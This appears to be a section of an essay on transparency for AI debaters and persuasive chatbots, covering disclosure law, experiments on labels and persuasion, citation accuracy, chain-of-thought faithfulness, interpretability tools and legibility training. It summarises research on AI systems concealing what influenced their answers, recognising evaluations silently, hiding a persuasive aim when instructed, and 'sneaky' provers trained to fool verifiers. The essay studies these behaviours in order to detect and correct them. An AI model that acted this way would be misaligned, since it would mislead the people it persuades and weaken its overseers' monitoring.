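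The guidelines also call for a system to disclose its nature whenever someone asks. That goes a little further than disclosure by design, and many of the models in *RealityTest* would have failed to do it on their own. But *RealityTest* tested the models without the filters and banners that a provider can add, so its results don't prove that the products built on them break the law.

Article 50(1) itself requires only that people be told they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines add that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as negotiating or making purchases, must disclose the person they are acting for. If regulators decide that the parenting website's chatbot is an agent, it might have to name the nurseries.

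Article 50(1) would not cover the spokesman at the public meeting, since the European Commission excludes machine output that a person passes on. Article 50(4) requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. His office could therefore post the speech online without a label if it had reviewed the speech and took editorial responsibility for it.

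A separate EU regulation on political advertising comes closer to requiring disclosure of aim and sponsor. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, political adverts must be labelled as political and name their sponsors, but the regulation does not cover chatbots.

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is narrower than Article 50. It makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to promote a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable. An unlabelled chatbot that argued for preschool subsidies when no sale or election was at stake would probably be outside the law. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended these rules, but a committee held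 it back in August 2025.

| Rule | Identity | Side | Aim | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | Only for agents, under the guidelines |
| EU political advertising rules (not chatbots) | No | No | Yes, by marking the advert as political | Yes |
| California's bot law | Only for deception about sales or elections | No | No | No |
| Disclosure by design (a proposal) | When someone asks directly | No | No | No |

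None of these rules would require a debater to reveal that someone had assigned its side.

### Whether disclosure protects the listener

The law focuses on disclosing that the speaker is a machine, but this disclosure does little to reduce persuasion. In Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 Americans read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

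The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, with a plausible range from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. About 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Older readers were an exception to the overall result, because messages labeled as AI-written persuaded them less than messages labeled as human-written. But Gallegos and colleagues checked five characteristics, including age, so this difference may be due to chance.

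Some earlier studies found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI rather than a human. People may rate a machine's argument lower and still move just as far towards its conclusion, which would explain the difference from later results. De Wynter and Yuan's small test with audio debates, however, suggested that people also move less when they know AI is involved.

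A label might matter more in a live conversation. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot in late July 2026. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, and everyone learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign for that policy. One group saw nothing more, while another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third group saw the label along with the position the chatbot would defend, its goal of changing their opinion and its actual instructions, which included an instruction to hide that goal.

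| What people saw | Average change in support, in points |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, goal and instructions | 6.3 |

After adjusting for differences between the issues, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points and ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. A simple explanation is that people didn't need the label to recognise the AI. Between 98 and 99 percent of every group, including the one with no label, knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Labels might have a larger effect in speech or on a social media feed, where machines are harder to recognise.

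Revealing the goal and instructions halved the effect, with an estimated reduction on all 60 issues. People who saw this disclosure also said they looked harder for flaws and thought of more counterarguments. This is encouraging because Tomaino found that people otherwise tend to argue back less against a machine.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the disclosure's parts, because people learned the chatbot's side, its aim and its orders to conceal that aim all at once. Such orders make any speaker look dishonest, so a debater that had never tried to hide its aim might lose less influence by declaring it. Even so, most chatbots in the persuasion trials declared neither side nor aim, so those trials may overstate how much a debater that declared both would sway people.

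The campaign stayed anonymous, so the experiment did not test sponsor disclosure. The nearest evidence comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), where ChatGPT persuaded people less, though still somewhat, after they saw a short message implying that it was biased against their political party. Naming a sponsor might likewise make a message less persuasive to people who distrust that sponsor and more persuasive to its supporters.

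People who are harder to persuade are also not necessarily better at judging arguments. Neither experiment tested whether people ended up closer to the truth. If the chatbot was right about a policy, a disclosure that halved its effect left people further from the right answer than they would have been without it. Disclosure protects listeners only if it makes them more sceptical of bad arguments than of good ones, which would require them to check something. Disclosure may encourage such checking. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labelling social media posts, cites a study of news articles in which detailed notes about the use of AI and human oversight led readers to check sources more often, but also reduced their trust in the news.

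### Disclosure as a right

One response to these experiments is that disclosure shouldn't be judged by its effect on persuasion. Russell said people have an absolute right to know when they are dealing with a machine, and such a right doesn't depend on whether the information changes anyone's mind. A patient is entitled to know that a trainee will perform her operation, even if she would have agreed anyway. If the hospital doesn't tell her, it has made a decision that was hers to make, even if the operation goes well.

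Applied to an AI debater, the argument is that people decide whether to have the conversation, how much effort to put into it and what to reveal about themselves, as well as whether to agree. Someone who thinks they are talking to a neighbour might happily spend fifteen minutes trying to change that person's mind about preschool, then feel cheated to learn that they were talking to a machine. The European Commission gives similar reasons, listing autonomy and human dignity among the purposes of Article 50 alongside the prevention of fraud and manipulation.

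This is a good argument for labels, but it supports the other disclosures at least as strongly. A parent deciding whether to spend time with the website's chatbot would probably care more that a nursery chain was paying for it than that it was software. A right to be told only that the speaker is a machine therefore seems too narrow.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the label did not make people noticeably warmer towards the chatbot or less likely to feel manipulated. This counts against one version of the objection that an ineffective label is worse than useless because it gives people false comfort. In that version, people who see "AI" on a chatbot may lower their guard because they feel that someone has dealt with the risk.

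People may also trust something too much because it has no label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on warnings on disputed posts. When only some posts carried a warning, people found the others more credible, even after the researchers had explained how the labelling worked. Something similar may happen when a model discloses that it is AI in some settings but not in others. Diep (2025), in *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, gave 16 models professional roles and asked how they had gained their expertise. The models revealed that they were AI in 30.8 percent of first answers as a financial adviser but only 3.5 percent as a neurosurgeon. Diep suggests that a model's honesty as a financial adviser could lead people to trust it too much on medicine, though the study did not test this on people.

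Patchy labelling could mislead voters in the same way. If some campaigns label the videos they make with AI and others don't, a viewer who has seen the labels could easily take an unlabelled fake for a real recording. Not every missing label would hide something important, since a campaign might only have used AI in place of stock footage.

Campaigns also have a reason not to disclose that they use chatbots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described a planned campaign conversation to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK, varying whether a person or a chatbot would conduct it and whether it would inform or persuade. People found the conversation less acceptable, and trusted the organisation behind it less, if it involved a chatbot or openly aimed to persuade. Campaigns that disclose these facts would therefore be at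 a disadvantage to those that hide them, which is a practical argument for making disclosure compulsory.

A listener may be able to work out that a speaker is a machine, but has to rely on whoever deployed it to disclose its instructions and sponsor. A parent talking to the website's chatbot, for example, has no way to inspect its instructions or find out independently who pays for it. Because even a compulsory disclosure can be false, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend that disclosures of purpose be binding and open to audit.

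## Tracing a debater's evidence and its reasons

A parent who learns that a nursery chain pays for a chatbot still doesn't know whether the chatbot's evidence is good. If the chatbot cites a study in which preschool reduced crime, the parent has to check whether the study exists and what it found. The fifth premise of the argument for trust therefore also covers the evidence behind a debater's claims and its reasons for making them.

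### Four checks on a piece of evidence

A judge can ask four things about any piece of evidence:

- **Existence:** Is there such a source?
- **Quotation:** Does the source contain those words?
- **Support:** Does the passage back up the claim?
- **Omission:** Did the debater leave out evidence that points the other way?

Policy debaters present evidence on cards, each with a quotation, a citation and a one-line tag. In an invented example, a debater argues for preschool subsidies with a card that quotes a study of one preschool programme: "By age 25, police had arrested 20 percent of the children who attended and 30 percent of those who did not." The card's tag is "Children who attended one preschool programme had fewer arrests."

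The study is on the journal's website, so the source exists. The sentence is on page nine, word for word. The tag claims no more than the sentence reports, so the passage supports it. (A tag such as "Preschool prevents crime" would have failed, because the children who attended may have come from better-off families.)

But the study followed only 120 children, and two much larger studies found no difference.

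| Study | Attended, later arrested | Did not attend, later arrested |
|---|---|---|
| The one on the card | 12 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Larger study A | 250 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 |
| Larger study B | 260 of 1,000 | 260 of 1,000 |
| All three | 522 of 2,060 (25.3%) | 528 of 2,060 (25.6%) |

Including all three studies shrinks the difference from 10 percentage points to 0.3, so a listener who relies on the card will be badly misled even though everything on it is true.

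The checks also take very different amounts of work. Anyone can look up a journal article in a minute, but finding out what a debater left out means searching for studies that may not exist, with no obvious stopping point. It's also unclear who should do that search. We don't expect advocates to volunteer the other side's best evidence, so in a debate the opponent should supply it. But a chatbot arguing alone has no opponent, so a card like this one could go unanswered.

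### Fixed stores and certified quotations

Software can do some of this work. Roush and colleagues designed DeepDebater so that every substantive claim must be traceable to a card in its database. Because the database is fixed, a program can look up a card to confirm that it exists and compare the quotation with the stored text. An opponent can search the same database for replies.

A program that compares words won't catch every misleading quotation, though. Cards have the important words highlighted, and a speaker who reads only those words can drop a phrase such as "in one small town" without changing the card's text. The comparison also doesn't test whether the passage supports the speaker's claims. DeepDebater, for example, presented Caparini's commentary on organised crime as proof that a North American Union was necessary.

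A store can also make omissions harder to notice, because neither side can find contrary studies there if it doesn't contain them. Students collected DeepDebater's cards to win debates, so the cards cover the arguments that students found useful. The system can also miss relevant cards because it matches keywords. A search for "preschool" and "crime" could miss a study of "early education" and "delinquency". Roush and colleagues chose this method because it is fast and uses little computing power, and they expect that searching by meaning, which uses more, would improve the system a lot.

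Michael and colleagues gave the judge more help. Their software certified quotations from the hidden story and also listed them in story order. A judge could then see that a character's apology came before the theft, even if a debater had quoted the theft first.

Certified quotations did not stop people from misleading the judge. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts that followed arguments from a single human adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Judges were more accurate in debates, even though debates used only 61 percent as much quoted text as single advisers did. Having an opponent choose some of the quotations seems to help more than quoting more text.

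### How often models' citations hold up

Most debaters don't draw their evidence from a fixed store, and many current models search the web and cite what they find. Three studies from 2026 tested such citations, mostly in reports by "deep research" agents, which run many searches before writing.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from ten models. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 percent of its links were dead, and 3 to 13 percent of its links were both dead and absent from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests that the model had made them up.

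Rao and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds, but the figures could be too high, because the archive misses many real pages and the method would count those pages as invented. The ten models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to invent fewer sources. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven research agents looked for papers on calcium binding, and five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, invented no citations.

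Invented links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them replace the bad ones. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 4.9 to 0.8 percent. The program could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the links, often because websites block automated visitors. When the researchers tried a sample of these in a browser, about a ninth were dead, so the true share of dead links was probably between 1 and 3 percent, which is still a big improvement. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, benefited less because it kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

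A bigger problem is whether the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions, then retrieved the pages the models cited. Another model judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
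| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

Links from GPT-5.4 almost always lead to a real page about the right subject, but about half the time the page doesn't support the claim. Newer versions weren't always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

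More searching made the models' citations less reliable. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as searches, the cited pages supported 79 percent of its claims. With up to 150 calls, they supported only 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble keeping track of which fact came from which page.

The method probably exaggerates the problem. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the source was never meant to support. The judge also marked uncertain cases as unsupported. If longer searches led to longer passages between citations, that could account for part of the drop. Still, these rules alone seem unlikely to explain a fall from 79 to 17 percent.

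Even the best agent in the calcium-binding test missed about half of the relevant papers that experts had listed. None of the agents had a side to defend, so they had no obvious reason to leave papers out deliberately. A debater could miss just as many and also leave out papers that weaken its case.

All three tests used research reports, not debate speeches, and debaters may be less careful. In the persuasion trials, chatbots tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. A judge with ten minutes would probably do best to open the source for the most important claim and read the passage. Checking that every link works would take longer and reveal less.

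### The assigned side and the prior answer

Even when its evidence is sound, a debater's speech doesn't show what the model would say without an assigned side. Researchers often call that answer the model's belief, but "prior answer" is a more cautious name, since they measure how the model responds to a neutral question.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether a model's prior answer affects how it debates. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist has to decide whether to keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, then reworded it and asked again. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models stayed consistent.

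Before a debate, a model could choose which side to defend. Its instructions described a judge who would probably disagree with its earlier answer. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of revenge might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they seldom switched when they were given no description of the judge. A debater's choice of side may therefore reflect what it has been told about the judge.

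All four models won more often when defending their prior answers. Carro and colleagues think this supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means defending something the model would otherwise reject.

But the prior answer may have been the easier side to defend. One question was whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. Most models would presumably say no, and so would the judge, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one debate format, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and on average chose the same side 84.5 percent of the time, whichever model argued for it. Having each model argue both sides made the comparison between models fair, but it couldn't separate the effect of a prior answer from that of having the easier side.

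The instructions may have added to the gap. They described a judge with a particular outlook, but the real judge had instructions to be objective. A debater that tried to please a vindictive judge, for example, would have tailored its case to an outlook the real judge had not been told to adopt.

The researchers also had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had made for and against its own prior answer. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the prior answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and leads people to tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to models. Another possibility is that the harder side needs more examples to sound reasonable.

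All the judges in the study were models, so people might react differently. But the ratings suggest that a listener can't infer a model's prior answer from how well it argues. The better-sounding case may be the one the model would reject if asked neutrally.

### Written reasoning and faithful explanation

Asking the debater to explain itself may not help. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason. If the applicant has a low income, the explanation is plausible, but it isn't faithful because it doesn't match what produced the decision. The applicant could get a better-paid job, reapply and be rejected again.

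Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, a series of reasoning steps that looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* that a model produces both the steps and the answer by predicting the next word, and that nothing in this process guarantees that the answer follows from the steps.

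*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model chose A only when it saw the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39 percent of the time.

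In most cases, the written reasoning left out something that had changed the answer. But these are old models, and a short multiple-choice question may not require much written reasoning. A model may need to write down its intermediate steps to solve a harder problem, which would make the text a better record of how it reached its answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, argues that this text is still worth reading because it may reveal a model's intention to misbehave. It also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that changes in how developers build models could make the method less useful.

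As models need to write less to solve problems, their written reasoning may leave out more of what matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

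### Reading a model's internal activity

Another approach is to look inside the model. As it processes text, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which affect what it writes next. They contain a lot of information, but a person can't read them directly.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the activations.

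The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised it was being evaluated, although it had not written this down. A similar tool might reveal that a debater had recognised a statistic as doubtful before using it.

But these descriptions may also be unfaithful, because the training rewards good reconstruction and does not directly reward a description for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to confirm what they found in their case studies.

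Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that the team now puts more effort into safety research that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved hard to produce. Tools that turn internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

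A judge watching a debate is unlikely to have such tools, because they require access to a model's activations, which companies don't normally give to users of their commercial models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained translators for some open models, so an outside researcher could examine a debater built on one of those.

### Argument graphs

Freedman and colleagues avoid the problem of explaining how a model reached its verdict by having a formula reach the verdict instead. Their system takes a claim and works in three steps:

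1. A language model writes an argument for the claim and an argument against it.
2. The model gives each argument a score from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores into a final score for the claim. If this is above 0.5, the system labels the claim true.

The arguments and the links between them form an argument graph. The claim has a starting score too, which can be a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim. The formula then moves this score towards 1 if the supporting argument is stronger and towards 0 if the attacking argument is stronger:

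final = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack), if support is larger

final = start − start × (attack − support), if attack is larger

Suppose the claim "Preschool reduces crime" starts at 0.5. The model's supporting argument is the small study from the evidence card, and the model scores it at 0.8. Its attacking argument, that family income matters more than preschool, scores 0.6. The final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the system labels the claim true.

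A user who notices that the study followed only 120 children might lower its score from 0.8 to 0.4. The attack, at 0.6, is then stronger than the support, so the final score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 and the label changes to false.

The user could also leave the scores alone and add the two larger studies as a new attack, with a score of 0.9. The formula combines several attacks by multiplying how far each falls short of 1:

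attack = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.96

This brings the claim down to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.8) = 0.42, and the label is again false. Readers can't tell from a graph what evidence it omits, but someone who knows about the missing evidence can add it and see how the result changes.

Freedman and colleagues call this contestability. They prove that raising the score of a supporting argument can never lower the claim's final score, and that raising the score of an opposing argument can never increase the claim's final score. A chatbot comes with no such guarantee. When a user objects, it may apologise and then repeat its conclusion, or abandon a correct answer because the user sounded annoyed.

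Repetition can distort the formula's result, which would matter in a debate. Suppose nobody adds the larger studies, but the opponent makes the point about family income three times in different words, and the system counts each version as a separate attack at 0.6. Together they are worth 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, which takes the claim from 0.6 down to about 0.43, so repetition alone reverses the verdict. This problem could not arise in Freedman and colleagues' tests, because each claim had only one argument on each side and, in larger graphs, each of those arguments had one argument for it and one against it. A system for real debates would have to recognise duplicates.

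### How much the arguments decide

Freedman and colleagues tested the system on true and false claims about common misconceptions, general reasoning and medicine. It was about as accurate as the same models when they were asked to write a chain of thought. That is a good result if the graph also provides a faithful explanation, but the accuracy depends heavily on the starting score.

On the medical claims, GPT-4o's three-node graph was right 83 percent of the time when it started from the model's own confidence and 74 percent when it started from a neutral 0.5. The model's confidence without any arguments was right 82 percent of the time. On average across all 22 combinations of model and dataset, starting from 0.5 made the three-node graphs about 6 points less accurate, while adding arguments to the model's confidence improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

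The formula helps explain this. If the model's confidence gives a claim a starting score of 0.8, the attack must be more than 0.375 stronger than the support to bring the final score below 0.5. The starting score therefore usually determines the verdict, and the graph doesn't explain where that score came from. A user who wants the arguments to determine the verdict can start from 0.5, but the system will make more mistakes. Newer models may write and score arguments well enough to remove this difference in accuracy, since most of the models tested were small and all were from 2024 or earlier.

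A broader objection is that the graph faithfully explains only the last step, in which the arguments and their scores produce the verdict. Anyone can check that step by redoing the arithmetic. But a language model wrote the arguments and chose the scores, and the graph doesn't show why. The model might have scored the small study at 0.8 because the study was careful, or because similar sentences appear often in its training data.

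This objection succeeds if the purpose is to understand the model. It matters less to a user who only wants to know whether preschool reduces crime, because that user can see the score of 0.8 and change it after reading the study. But a user with a mistaken belief can just as easily change a correct score. Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested the system with people, so it's unclear whether users' changes would make the verdicts more accurate.

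TreeDebater's scored trees don't have this advantage. A language model makes the final choice of arguments, so changing a score might not change the speech.

### Whether a judge needs the speaker's reasons

Perhaps a judge doesn't need a faithful explanation of why an AI debater makes an argument. A mathematical proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who wrote it, and a barrister's private opinion of the client is not evidence in court. Everyone at a debate already knows that the AI is defending its side because someone told it to. If the judge can assess each argument on its merits, the model's own reasons for making it seem irrelevant.

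Learning how a debater answered the question before the debate could make the judge less accurate. Suppose a model argues for preschool subsidies, and the judge learns that it opposes them when asked neutrally. The judge might take this as evidence that the case is wrong and ignore good arguments. But the earlier answer is another statement by the same model, and deserves only as much weight as the model's record on similar questions justifies. Where the motion depends on values, it's hard to say what would count as a good record.

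This argument is convincing when the judge can check everything, as with a short proof. But an AI debater can easily make more claims than a judge has time to look up. Knowing something about how the debater works would then help the judge decide which claims to check first. For example, a statistic that the model wrote from memory needs checking more urgently than one that software copied from a database.

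The argument also fails for omissions. A judge could confirm that every word of the invented evidence card is accurate and still not know about the two larger studies. Knowing how the debater selected the card helps the judge evaluate it.

A record of a debater's searches would be more useful than an account of its reasoning for finding out what evidence it left out. Ordinary software can log each query and its results without relying on the model to describe itself. If the log showed that a search had found three studies and the speech had used only the smallest, the judge would know what was missing. If the search had not found the larger studies, the opponent could see the debater's search terms and try others. A log would not cover what a model remembers from training, so it works best for debaters that must take their evidence from retrieved documents.

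The log wouldn't show why the model passed over the larger studies. It might have ignored them to win, or lost track of them among dozens of results. The reason makes no difference to the judge, because the three studies together show almost no effect. But the developer needs to know it, because a model that loses track of its sources may need a better way of keeping notes, while one that has learned to hide studies that weaken its case will probably do it again when nobody is reading the log.

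## How to test whether a debater is transparent

Calling a debater transparent could mean that its developer has published material such as search logs, or that people can use this material to find out what they need to know. A published search log doesn't help a judge who never opens it or can't tell which results matter.

### Publishing information and finding things out

The publication standard measures transparency by what a developer has released, such as the code, the training data, the debater's instructions, its sources and its sponsor's name. IBM would have scored fairly well because it released papers and datasets from Project Debater.

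This standard is easy to apply because an inspector can confirm in a minute that the sponsor's name is on the page, and a developer who fails can't blame inattentive judges. Publication can also protect people who never read what is published. If a journalist finds that a preschool chatbot's instructions forbid it to mention payments to stay-at-home parents, she can tell everyone else.

But perhaps no journalist will look at what the developer publishes. The BBC essay *A Point of View* makes this objection to transparency in general, arguing that many people won't find the published information, will find it obscure, or won't be able to work out whether to trust it. A developer can even score well on transparency by publishing too much. A list of 400 retrieved articles discloses every source, but a judge with ten minutes would learn more from the three passages the speech relies on.

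The checking standard is instead based on what a judge with a specified amount of time and skill can find out. For example, it might require that an adult with no research training, given ten minutes and a web browser, can usually tell whether a speech's sources support its main claims. This standard is much closer to what the fifth premise requires, and a developer can't meet it by releasing files that nobody can use.

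The result depends on the judge. A statistician may notice in seconds that a study followed only 120 children, but a tired parent may miss it, so the same debater could pass with one judge and fail with the other. Recruiting judges also costs more than going through a checklist of files.

Stating how much time and skill the judges had solves part of this problem. Testing laboratories rate a safe by how many minutes it resists someone with particular tools, and the rating is useful even though burglars differ. The judges need to resemble the debater's real audience, since a test with law students is weak evidence of how transparent the debater would be to people at a public meeting. The developer also still has to publish some information, because no judge can check a source that the developer keeps secret.

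### Training models to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured something close to the checking standard in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a model's answers legible if people accept the correct ones and reject incorrect ones that look similar. Their study at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics.

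In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving the same question, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from a less heavily trained model.

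To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier practises telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

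The verifier then also trains on the prover's new solutions, so a trick that fooled it in one round is less likely to work in the next.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in that version is correct, so a reader who checked only the calculations would miss the mistake.

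In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of whether a solution was correct, each within 45 seconds and without a calculator or scratch paper. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as training went on. By the end of training, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct.

Training for legibility, however, improved the model's accuracy only about half as much as training on correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60 percent with legibility training and 80 percent without it.

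It's less clear how well people can spot deliberate deception. A debater defending a false claim is more like the sneaky prover, but the incorrect solutions in the main test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues showed people sneaky solutions only in a pilot study with ten participants, who caught fewer of those from later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

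The researchers also excluded four people from the main test because their judgements were no better than chance. Excluding them makes sense when comparing models, but an audit of a public debater should include such people, since its audience will include them.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and learns to keep the same answer. The solver was right on 57.0 percent of new problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 percent. A single model trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' was right on only 22.3 percent.

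The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee note that the single model had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They also didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

A debating system could divide the work in a similar way, with one model doing the research and another presenting each claim beside the passage that supports it. This might help a judge check the claims, but it would not show how the first model chose its evidence. A translator can also preserve mistakes. In Kim and Lee's experiment, 43 percent of the answers the translator worked from were wrong.

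### An invented audit

Unlike mathematics problems, policy debates don't come with an answer key, but an auditor can create a partial one by planting flaws in speeches and checking whether judges find them. The audit below and its results are invented.

An auditor collects 100 transcripts from an AI debater that argues about preschool and checks every citation by hand. In 50 of them, she rewrites one claim so that its source no longer supports it. For example, she changes "children who attended one programme had fewer arrests" to "preschool prevents crime".

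Three people with no research training judge each transcript separately. Each has ten minutes to decide whether it misuses a source. One sees only the speech and its citations. Another also sees the debater's disclosures, which are the cited passages and the search log. The third sees the speech and its citations with a warning that AI systems often misuse sources, but not the disclosures.

| What the judge saw | Flawed transcripts flagged | Sound transcripts flagged |
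|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Speech and disclosures | 35 of 50 (70%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Speech and warning | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The detection rate is the share of flawed transcripts that judges flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones they flag. The warning only made judges more suspicious of every transcript. It raised the detection rate as much as the disclosures did, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 30 points. Judges with the warning classified 60 of the 100 transcripts correctly, the same number as judges who saw only the speech, while those with the disclosures classified 75 correctly.

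False alarms matter even more when flaws are rare. Suppose that in real use only one speech in ten misuses a source. Out of 1,000 speeches, judges with the disclosures would correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag 180, so 28 percent of their flags would be right. Judges with the warning would also correctly flag 70 but would wrongly flag 450, so only 13 percent of their flags would be right, and people would soon learn to ignore those flags.

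A low false-alarm rate isn't enough either, since a judge who never flags anything has a perfect one.

Telling judges to check more doesn't solve the problem, because people make mistakes when they check. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for this. Suppose a long report is either entirely sound or has unsupported citations one time in ten, and a judge checks citations at random. If she carries out each check correctly with probability c, the chance that a bad report survives one check is at most

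1 − c × 0.1

With c at 0.99, that is 0.901. To keep the chance of accepting a bad report below 5 percent, she needs 29 citations to pass in a row. But over 29 checks, her own slips could make her reject 25 percent of sound reports. If she is tired and slips once in twenty checks, she needs 31 passes and could reject 80 percent of sound reports. An audit therefore has to allow for how reliably people check, as well as how long they have.

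The hypothetical audit would need more transcripts. With only 50 flawed ones, the measured 30-point gain in detection could reflect a true gain of anywhere from about 11 to 49 points, and the results would be consistent with a 15-point rise in false alarms. The auditor would also need to plant other kinds of flaw, such as leaving out a contrary study, and report the results for each kind separately.

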